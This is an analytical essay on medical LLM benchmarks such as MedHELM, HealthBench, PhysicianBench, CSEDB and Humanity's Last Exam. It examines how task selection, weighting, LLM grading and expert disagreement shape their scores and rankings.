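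*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) offers a precise test of whether a benchmark can settle a decision, such as whether to deploy a system. It can do so only if the same decision is right for every system with the same benchmark evidence. Suppose two chatbots both score 95% on MedQA, but only one draws out a patient's symptoms, so a clinic should use only that one. The score can't settle which to use, however accurately it is measured. Critics can then look for a measurement that would distinguish the two, here perhaps a test of how the chatbots take a history, rather than object to benchmarks in general.

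The best counterweight to Zhang and colleagues, though not written as a reply, comes from Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They agree that benchmarks are not enough, but try to work out how much of the shortfall better benchmarks could remove. Their example is the user study by Bean and colleagues, in which success at naming a condition fell from 95% to 34%:

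| Change | Success rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors describe the case in full, in one message | 95% | |
| Patients write the message instead | 83% | 12 |
| Patients have a longer conversation with the model | 64% | 19 |
| Patients give the final answer themselves | 34% | 30 |

A benchmark could include the first two changes by using patients' own words and real conversations. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 of the 61 lost points to these two changes. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, which a benchmark of conversations cannot measure. Raman and colleagues propose that developers list each benchmark's assumptions and that hospitals test them in stages, starting with those that are cheap to test and running trials only for the important ones that remain.

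The split is only an illustration, since it comes from one study and Raman and colleagues caution that the numbers may not generalise. The loss of the last 30 points also depends partly on the model, as well as on human behaviour. A model that named one likely condition and explained why it was urgent might persuade more people than one that offered a list, so developers could reduce that loss too.

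Still, the staged approach is more practical than requiring a prospective study of every model. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Developers released several generations of models in between. If every new version needed its own trial, with perhaps 100,000 patients, hospitals would always be using old models or untested ones. Measuring once how often clinicians follow a tool's advice, and occasionally checking whether that has changed, would cost far less. Alaa and colleagues also argue in favour of benchmarks because most researchers cannot install a model in a health system to see whether it helps.

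Both camps would still use benchmarks to choose candidate models, so the choice of benchmarks matters even to those who would never deploy a model because of its score. In the NYU study, the top three systems on MedQA were also the three that physicians rated highest. In the study by Alaa and colleagues, shortlisting the top three on MedQA would have excluded Llama 3 and Chimera Llama, the two best models on hospital notes, and a later trial of the shortlisted models would not have revealed the mistake.

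## How have clinicians helped to build medical benchmarks?

Clinicians have mostly helped by reviewing lists of tasks and writing test cases and grading criteria. They have had much less say in how much each kind of work counts towards the overall score. A suite can therefore still have benchmark selection bias even if dozens of clinicians worked on it.

### How MedHELM chose its tasks

Most medical suites start from existing datasets, but the team behind Stanford's MedHELM first listed the tasks that people in healthcare do and then looked for datasets to match. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that they took the tasks in the JAMA review of LLM research and worked with one clinician to reorganise them into a draft of 98 tasks, in 21 subcategories and five broad categories.

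They then surveyed 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions, for about half an hour each. The clinicians sorted the subcategories into the five categories and put 96.7% of them where the team had intended. They rated the completeness of the list at 4.21 out of 5 and left 107 comments. After revisions, the list had 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

The comments were probably the most useful part. The 96.7% shows only that the labels are clear, and someone with no medical training could probably guess that "scheduling resources and staff" belongs under "administration and workflow". The survey also didn't cover how often each task comes up or how much harm a mistake would do, so its results can't be used to weight the tasks on a leaderboard. Because the draft came from published research, clinicians were reacting to tasks that researchers had already studied, and they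 may have overlooked work that nobody had thought of giving to an LLM.

Next, the team gathered at least one benchmark for every subcategory. Of the 37 benchmarks, 19 already existed and the team made five from medical datasets not previously used to test LLMs. The other 13 were new, and 12 of those use health records. Many of the new ones fill gaps in administration, using data from Stanford's hospital system on tasks such as matching referrals to clinics. Partners abroad supplied data on mental health counselling from India and care plans from Nigeria.

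Some of the resulting tasks are very different from exam questions. In one, the model reads the note from a child's ADHD appointment and determines whether the clinician asked about medication side effects. A hospital could use this to check whether its doctors follow guidelines.

### MedHELM's results

The published results cover nine models, the newest from early 2025, so they are now a historical record. Scores run from 0 to 1.

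| Model | Win rate | Mean score | Clinical notes | Decision support | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
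| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Every model did better on clinical notes than on administration. Bedi, Cui and colleagues suggest that language models are suited to writing and that their training data may contain little administrative material. The grading could also explain much of the gap. A jury of three language models rated each answer in all six note-writing benchmarks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jurors' average ratings for clarity ranged from 4.7 to 5.0, so almost any fluent text got close to full marks on a third of the grade. The five administration benchmarks compare the model's answer with a fixed key, which is stricter. A hospital shouldn't conclude from these scores that models are ready to write notes but not to handle referrals.

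Bedi, Cui and colleagues also compared MedHELM's ranking with general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on the general leaderboards to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. They conclude that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict how well a model does medical work.

These falls are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the percentiles seem to come from different groups of models. Gemini 2.0 Flash came sixth of nine on MedHELM and GPT-4o came fifth, which gives the 44th and 56th percentiles (4/9 and 5/9). No rank among nine models gives the 86th or 80th percentile. A model can beat 86% of a long list with many weak models and still come sixth among nine strong ones, without being any worse at medicine. A fair comparison would rank the same nine models on both.

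### The selection that remains in MedHELM

MedHELM's mean score and win rate weight every benchmark equally, so a kind of work counts for more if the team found more benchmarks for it.

| Category | Tasks on the list | Benchmarks | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 30 | 12 | 32% |
| Patient communication | 28 | 8 | 22% |
| Medical research | 25 | 6 | 16% |
| Clinical notes | 19 | 6 | 16% |
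| Administration | 19 | 5 | 14% |

These shares are roughly in line with the number of tasks, although the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much of a hospital's work they represent. The imbalance is much larger within decision support, where the clinical knowledge subcategory has only four of the 121 tasks but seven of the 37 benchmarks. That gives it 19% of the weight, more than all of administration. Four of the seven benchmarks are sets of exam-style questions, including MedQA and MedMCQA, because exam questions were the easiest material to find, even though the team wanted to move away from exams.

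At the other extreme, 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark. The subcategory for predicting patients' risks and outcomes covers 10 tasks, from forecasting readmissions to managing screening programmes. Its only benchmark, EHRSHOT, consists of yes-or-no questions about a patient's future, based on the codes in the patient's record. MedHELM's claim to full coverage is therefore true of subcategories but not of tasks. Bedi, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven distribution limits what they can conclude about areas with few benchmarks.

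MedHELM shows how adding benchmarks to a category that already has many can affect a leaderboard. When Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) released it as a preprint, it had 35 benchmarks, ten of them in decision support. The journal version added two more in that category. The strongest model at decision support, o3-mini, rose from a 64% win rate to 66%, and from a tie for second place to a tie for first. The additions probably account for this, although other scores may also have changed between versions.

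For these nine models, the bias has little effect on which one has the highest mean score. o3-mini still leads if the five categories are weighted equally. Based on the published category scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would overtake o3-mini only if administration had more than about two-thirds of the weight. A buyer interested only in administration would have preferred either Claude model to o3-mini, but each scored just two points higher.

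### The dispute over private data

Warner and colleagues, who built the rival suite Medmarks, object that MedHELM relies mostly on restricted datasets that "prevent community replication". Sayed and Schuldt add that closed leaderboards may discourage smaller labs, whose models might struggle to be recognized fairly.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues say they keep data private because they have to protect patients' privacy and want to keep the test items out of models' training data. Private items also let them check whether a model that does well on public tests does equally well on unseen ones. Developers can ask the team to run a model on the private benchmarks and publish the results, which partly answers the concern about smaller labs. Running the whole suite cost an estimated $805 to $1,850 per model.

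But this arrangement lets outsiders obtain a score without letting them check it, and reference answers can be wrong. In a benchmark built on the MIMIC hospital records, the team found that some reference answers contained facts from the patient's record that the model had not been given. Other researchers with access to MIMIC could find the same fault, but only the team and its partners could find such a fault in a private referral benchmark.

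As a partial remedy, Bedi, Cui and colleagues suggest creating artificial datasets that resemble the private ones, which outsiders could then inspect.

### HealthBench: criteria for each conversation

OpenAI built HealthBench, released in May 2025, with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The company argued that many existing tests were unrealistic, lacked proper validation against medical opinion or left models no room to improve.

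In each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, the model must write the best reply it can to the user's last message. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria such as including a necessary fact or avoiding jargon. A language model then checks the reply against each criterion.

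In this invented example, a user writes, "My father is 78 and takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for his aches?" The table shows the points that three possible replies would earn.

| Criterion | Points available | Brief reply | Thorough reply | Reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Suggests paracetamol and advises checking the dose | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
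| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks about stomach ulcers and kidney disease | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says that a low dose for a few days is safe | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| **Total** | | 17 | 25 | 3 |

The example uses the scoring rule that Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give for HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark from OpenAI:

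score = points earned / total of the positive points

The positive points total 25, so the brief reply scores 68%, the thorough one 100% and the reassuring one 12%. A multiple-choice question could not distinguish the replies this finely. The negative criterion is especially useful because it penalises a reply that gives the right warning and then contradicts it.

The example also illustrates a criticism from the MedHELM team, who write that HealthBench's rubrics reward "exhaustive, risk-averse responses". The brief reply answers the question safely but loses 32 points for omissions. Each reasonable criterion a physician adds makes the ideal reply longer. A longer reply may suit a member of the public with no one else to ask, but a busy doctor might prefer the brief one. The MedHELM team also object that the model writes only one reply, so it cannot ask a question and use the answer, and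 that HealthBench omits routine jobs such as reviewing orders. They have a competing benchmark and report no experiment on the effect of length. However, OpenAI later added a penalty for long answers.

Choosing among HealthBench's conversations or criteria can change the results completely. OpenAI released two subsets, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria with strong support from physicians. In a chart published by OpenAI, its models scored as follows:

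| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o looks nearly as good as its successors in the Consensus column but useless in the Hard column. The two GPT-5 models also swap places on Consensus, though the gap is under one point.

The full HealthBench has since become much less useful for comparing models. For *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), an open project to evaluate medical AI, tested eight models of very different strengths. It left HealthBench out of its index because the models' scores were too close together. The cutoff was a standard deviation of four points.

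### HealthBench Professional: the effect of choosing hard cases

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test how models answer clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed. For each case, one physician held a conversation with a model, rated the reply from 1 to 7 and wrote a rubric. Another checked the case's realism and difficulty and the quality of the rubric, and a final review settled disagreements. About two-thirds of the cases come from physicians using ChatGPT for Clinicians in their ordinary work. In the rest, physicians tried to make the model fail.

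OpenAI then selected 525 cases from 15,079 candidates, and made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as they had been in the original pool. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it changes what the average means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the original cases are difficult, and that two models score as follows:

| Model | Typical cases | Difficult cases | Average with 10% difficult | Average with 35% difficult |
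|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 75 | 62.5 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 68 | 63 |

A's average drops by 12.5 points and B moves into first place, although neither model has changed. B is the better choice for a clinic that wants help with its hardest cases. A clinic that wants help with all its cases would do better with A, assuming mistakes on difficult cases do no more harm than mistakes on typical ones.

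The real scores show a similar drop, with ChatGPT for Clinicians scoring 69.0 on typical cases from ordinary work but 59.0 overall. The overall score is therefore not an estimate of how often the product gives doctors a good answer.

The way OpenAI identified difficult cases may also affect comparisons between companies. As OpenMFM points out, physicians rated difficulty by looking at replies from OpenAI's models. A question that one of those models answered badly might be easy for another company's model, so the selection could put OpenAI at a disadvantage. On the other hand, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers and might give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

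The mix of tasks in a benchmark also affects how large a lead it shows. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4 and beat the plain version of that model by 10.9 points overall. Both scored roughly 51 on questions about patients' care, which make up about half the benchmark. On writing and documentation, which make up 27% of the cases, the product scored 64.1 and the plain model 34.6. That difference accounts for about eight of the 10.9 points.

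The length penalty takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which discourages padding but not thoroughness. In the warfarin example, even the smallest criterion is worth two of the 25 points, or 8% of the score, so a model would gain by writing another 500 characters to meet it.

Testing software can discard some of the physicians' work. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that in 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends a follow-up, such as a request to put the previous answer in a table. The standard testing program they used gave the model only the last message, so the model had to guess what belonged in the table. Including the whole conversation raised their own system's score by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with another.

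### PhysicianBench: acting in a records system

While HealthBench Professional grades what a model writes, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can carry out clinical tasks in an electronic health record. Each of the 100 tasks comes from a real case in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The model works in a copy of a records system that holds one patient's data. It has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place any orders and write a note, which takes 27 steps on average.

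Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, checking whether the instructions were clear, the medicine was sound, the grading criteria were complete and the facts matched the patient's record. A language model then proposed edits based on their comments, and the physicians approved or rejected each one. Rejected edits went back for another round.

The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and a model must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. Some checkpoints inspect the record itself, which catches a mistake that grading only the text would miss. In a comparison of two leading models, the most common failure in taking action was writing the correct order in the note but never placing it. The best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks.

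InclusionMed has since tested newer models on both benchmarks. The table shows its ten highest-ranked models, with their scores on the HealthBench Professional cases that involve clinical decisions:

| Model | HealthBench Professional, clinical decisions | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 62 |
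| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 41 |
| Grok 4.7 | 53.5 | 47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.9 | 53 |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.02, or practically zero. Physicians helped to build both benchmarks, but a hospital would buy an OpenAI model based on one and an Anthropic model based on the other. The choice of benchmark evidently still matters when experts are involved.

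The true disagreement is probably smaller than this. These ten models have the highest averages on an index that includes both benchmarks, so a model that is weak on one had to be strong on the other to make the list. This selection alone lowers the correlation. Each model also attempted the PhysicianBench tasks only once, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Scoring rules also account for some of the gap. HealthBench Professional gives partial credit and PhysicianBench does not. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra about 87%, but requiring them to pass every checkpoint widened the difference from four points to 16. The strict rule has a medical argument behind it, since one dangerous omission can make a whole treatment plan unsafe. But it also penalizes a minor omission from a note as heavily as a missing prescription.

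### CSEDB: weights based on harm

A Chinese benchmark, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), is designed to distinguish between such mistakes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*. Seven clinical experts agreed on 30 criteria, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds until they reach a consensus. Thirty-two specialists then developed and revised 2,069 questions covering 26 hospital departments.

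Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5. Failing to assess a patient's risk of suicide has a weight of 5 because it could be fatal. An incomplete follow-up plan has a weight of 2, and a misread test report has a weight of 1. Because the weights are published, readers can dispute them. For example, a weight of 1 for misreading a test report may be too low, since that mistake can lead to a fatal error.

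The weights noticeably affect the overall score. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 54.7% on safety, 62.3% on effectiveness and 57.2% overall, which implies that safety carried about two-thirds of the weight. If every criterion had counted equally and had the same number of questions, safety would have carried 57% of the weight.

MedGPT, a medical model, scored highest, beating the runner-up by 15.3% overall and 19.8% on safety. Its developer, Medlinker, is the first affiliation listed on the paper. The emphasis on safety therefore widened the lead of a model from a company that helped to create the test. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking was much the same with other LLM judges, and that MedGPT still led by about 10% when they translated a sample of questions into English. The choice of judge or language is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the criteria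 may still reflect the same priorities that guided MedGPT's development. To test that, a group with no model in the comparison would have to choose the criteria.

### Five jobs for experts

"Built with physicians" can thus describe very different kinds of help. Across these five benchmarks, clinicians did some or all of the following jobs:

| Job | What clinicians did | Problem it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
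| List tasks | MedHELM: 29 clinicians reviewed a draft list | Whole kinds of work are missing |
| Write items | HealthBench Professional: physicians held the conversations. PhysicianBench: physicians wrote and reviewed tasks based on real cases. CSEDB: specialists developed and revised the questions | Cases are unrealistic or unclear |
| Write criteria | HealthBench and HealthBench Professional: physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. PhysicianBench: physicians reviewed the checkpoints. CSEDB: seven experts agreed on 30 general criteria | A fluent but unsafe answer scores well |
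| Grade answers | MedHELM and CSEDB: clinicians graded a small sample to check the LLM judges | The judge misapplies the criteria |
| Set weights | HealthBench Professional: rubrics assign points to each criterion. CSEDB: weights reflect clinical severity | A trivial mistake counts as much as a fatal one |

Doing one of these jobs well doesn't make up for neglecting another. MedHELM has the most carefully reviewed list of tasks, but it grades every open-ended answer on the same three general qualities. HealthBench has detailed criteria for each conversation, but they can't cover types of work that the conversations leave out.

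Language models or programs do nearly all the grading in all five benchmarks, mainly because clinicians' time is scarce and expensive. Cost is a weaker reason for clinicians' limited role in setting weights. The clinicians who set weights decided how much one mistake should count compared with another, but none of the published accounts describes clinicians deciding how much a whole kind of work, such as writing notes or arranging referrals, should count in the overall score. In MedHELM, that still depends on how many datasets the team could find.

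## How reliable is expert judgement, and whose judgement counts?

Giving clinicians more say in a benchmark helps only if their judgement is good, and their judgement of a single answer's quality is often unreliable. Physicians disagree about the same answer, tests written by experts have errors in their answer keys, and recent models outscore physicians on two tests that physicians helped to write. Experts have a clearer advantage in knowing which tasks matter and how much harm a mistake would do. But people in many different jobs hold that knowledge, and the best-known medical benchmarks rely mostly on physicians.

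### How much do clinicians agree?

MedHELM uses a jury of language models to grade open-ended answers, so its team checked whether the jury rates answers as clinicians would. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers (31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions). *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* gives the results as intraclass correlations. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from disagreement among the raters. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and near 0 if their ratings have nothing in common.

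The clinicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.43, and the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47. With only 56 answers, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the raters' disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation is then 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.41. If the same raters judged answers whose quality had a standard deviation of 1 point, it would be 0.74. The clinicians' figure may therefore be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, and such answers are also the hardest to rank.

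The MedHELM paper argues that its jury of language models is good enough because it agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with each other. But matching a low level of agreement doesn't show that either group is right. Clinicians and language models could both prefer fluent notes and overlook the same missing drug. Even BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference text, cleared this low bar. It reached 0.44, also slightly above the agreement between clinicians, though the paper says such measures can't assess medical accuracy or safety.

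Agreement also depends on which experts a study recruits. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers. The author and one clinician gave the same verdict on 47 of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the level expected by chance. Kappa between the two independent clinicians was only 0.47. A study that used only the first pair would have reported almost perfect agreement.

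The rule for counting agreement can matter as much. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

### Can a model stand in for the physicians?

Some studies find that LLM judges agree well with experts. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge scored the same clinical notes with a structured rubric, and on one dataset their scores had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.87. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), an LLM jury agreed with the original expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases and the jury scored 300.

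*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from Williams and colleagues, who compared five LLM judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining judges helped little. A judge that recognises a complete answer may still miss a dangerous one, so a benchmark's makers need to check judges on each criterion separately.

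*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that high overall agreement can also hide favouritism. Suppose an LLM judge grades 100 answers from each of ten models and agrees with physicians on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%. If all 20 errors favour the model from the judge's own developer, that model gains 20 percentage points, which could easily put it first.

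For HealthBench, OpenAI compared the verdicts of its grader, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians. The Decoder reports that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But this check covered 34 standard criteria, whereas the benchmark has about 48,000, most of them written for a single conversation.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines why physicians disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case, and neither the physician's specialty nor the topic labels helped to explain it.

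Clearer cases might reduce disagreement among physicians somewhat. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation. Surprisingly, whether medicine had a settled answer made no difference.

The rating scale can also add disagreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to rate long clinical answers, found that separating "agree" from "partially agree" made the ratings more variable but no more useful. Merging such categories makes ratings more reliable, but it also makes two good models harder to tell apart.

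### Wrong answers in an expert-written exam

An exam with fixed answers avoids disagreement among graders, but its scores are reliable only if the answers are right. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025, FutureHouse audited the exam's chemistry and biology answers using human review and its own AI tools for searching scientific literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of these answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

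One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing that hour only for vials. On their reading, an ampoule should be used immediately, and a model that gave this safer answer would have been marked wrong.

The way HLE's makers collected questions made such errors more likely. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the makers' own account in *Nature*, explains that contributors first tried their questions on leading models and could submit only those that the models failed. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. A question with a wrong official answer passes easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If only 5% of the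 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and the models "failed" all of those, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 survivors, or 27%. (This is only a rough illustration, since some attempts may have been revisions of the same question.)

Human review was supposed to catch the errors, but HLE's reviewers were not expected to verify every solution in full. Contributors also had a financial reason to find questions that models failed, with prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

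The makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, replied with lower estimates. They had recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. A targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, so much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from the rule for deciding what counts as an error.

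The makers make a good case for using several reviewers, because sometimes only one reviewer knew the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. They make a weaker case for questions based on contributors' unpublished research experience, which outsiders often can't check in the literature. If nobody else can confirm an answer, a model's developer can't tell whether the model lacks rare knowledge or the contributor made a mistake.

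A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later checked all 2,500 questions. The team kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Some revisions corrected only the worked solution or the notation, so the 73% of questions that were revised or marked as uncertain did not all have wrong answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, about 38% had an invalid answer.

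The corrections raised every model's score on the text-only questions:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14 | 48 |
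| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 8 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8 | 43 |

The errors had made all the models look less capable, but correcting them changed the overall ranking only by breaking one tie. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first, so errors could matter more for a leaderboard with closer scores.

Some of the gain may come from how the corrections were made. The reviewers looked at leading models' answers when deciding which questions were faulty, and this could have biased them towards answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions.

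Some new LLM judges can also correct experts' poor reference answers while grading, without being asked to. Warner and colleagues note this in a footnote and call it both a benefit and an issue. A model that answers correctly gets credit even if the reference answer is wrong. But the score is then no longer based strictly on the published answers, and a judge could also overrule a correct one.

### When models outscore physicians

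If models can find mistakes in experts' answers, perhaps experts are no longer needed to test models. The results of both HealthBench tests support this argument.

Physicians wrote their own replies to some of the conversations in the original HealthBench, and the replies they wrote without AI help scored lowest. Physicians could improve replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 matched or beat the physicians on all five qualities that the benchmark grades, such as accuracy and completeness, The Decoder reports. GPT-4.1 also graded the replies, including its own. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

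HealthBench Professional gave physicians better conditions. According to OpenMFM, the physicians answered cases in their own specialty, with unlimited time but no AI help. They could also search the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
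| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

On HealthBench Professional, the physicians came close to the general models, and only OpenAI's clinical product was far ahead. The physicians may have lost points because their answers were short. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A rubric that gives points for each useful fact puts short answers at a disadvantage. HealthBench Professional's length penalty offsets little of this, since a 500-word answer of about 3,000 characters would lose only three points. The grader was again an OpenAI model.

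OpenAI deliberately added cases that its own models found difficult, which should have helped the physicians. Newer models have also improved, with GPT-6 Astra scoring more than 10 points higher than GPT-5.4 on cases that involve clinical decisions. Leading models now write better answers to clinical questions than physicians do, at least by standards written by other physicians.

Those standards can give very different impressions of the same product. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Yet the product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The benchmark has harder cases and compares each answer with an ideal one, whereas the doctors judged whether an answer was acceptable. A hospital that read only one of these figures could badly misjudge the product.

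### What experts know besides the answer

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to write letters to family doctors when patients go home. The model may answer questions about drug interactions better than anyone on the ward could. But the ward's nurses and doctors know that family doctors turn first to the list of changed medicines, that leaving a discontinued blood thinner on that list could kill someone, and that the letter is useless if it arrives after the patient's next appointment. A benchmark designer can use this knowledge to decide what to test, how heavily to penalise each error and how quickly the model has to respond.

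A model could generate some of these points from its training data, but it has no information about how a particular ward works unless someone provides it. Experts can provide it even if the model outperforms them on medical knowledge, so the HealthBench results don't remove this advantage.

Experts should still have to justify their judgements about importance. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians assigned points to each criterion without explaining why one should count more than another. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This is a good way to check whether a warning belongs in an answer, and it lets readers see the reason. Guidelines help less in deciding whether a late letter is worse than an incomplete one.

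As models improve, the safest use of physicians' time also changes. A single physician who marks a model's answer to a difficult question as wrong may know less than the model. HLE's history suggests that such questions need several reviewers who check the literature. For questions about priorities, the larger problem is finding people who do the work.

### Who counts as an expert?

MedHELM's task list covers scheduling, billing and other work that administrators and support staff do. Most of the paper describes its 29 reviewers as "practicing clinicians", but the ethics statement describes them as physicians. If they were physicians, they judged whether the list of billing tasks was complete even though they rarely assign billing codes.

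Similarly, pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications in the United States can use OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, but physicians wrote the cases and criteria in HealthBench Professional. A pharmacist might care more about whether an answer gives the exact dose form, and a nurse about whether a patient can follow the instructions at home. *WHBench* shows that a wider panel is possible, since its panel includes fertility nurses alongside surgeons, obstetricians and cancer specialists.

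*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) applied HealthBench's criteria to answers about sexual and reproductive health and found that the cases and rubrics also lacked patients' perspectives. In the researchers' work with communities, people with limited literacy preferred brief next steps and clear warning signs to detailed guidance, especially for urgent questions such as when to take emergency contraception. HealthBench gave low scores to some answers that local clinicians would have considered safe and useful.

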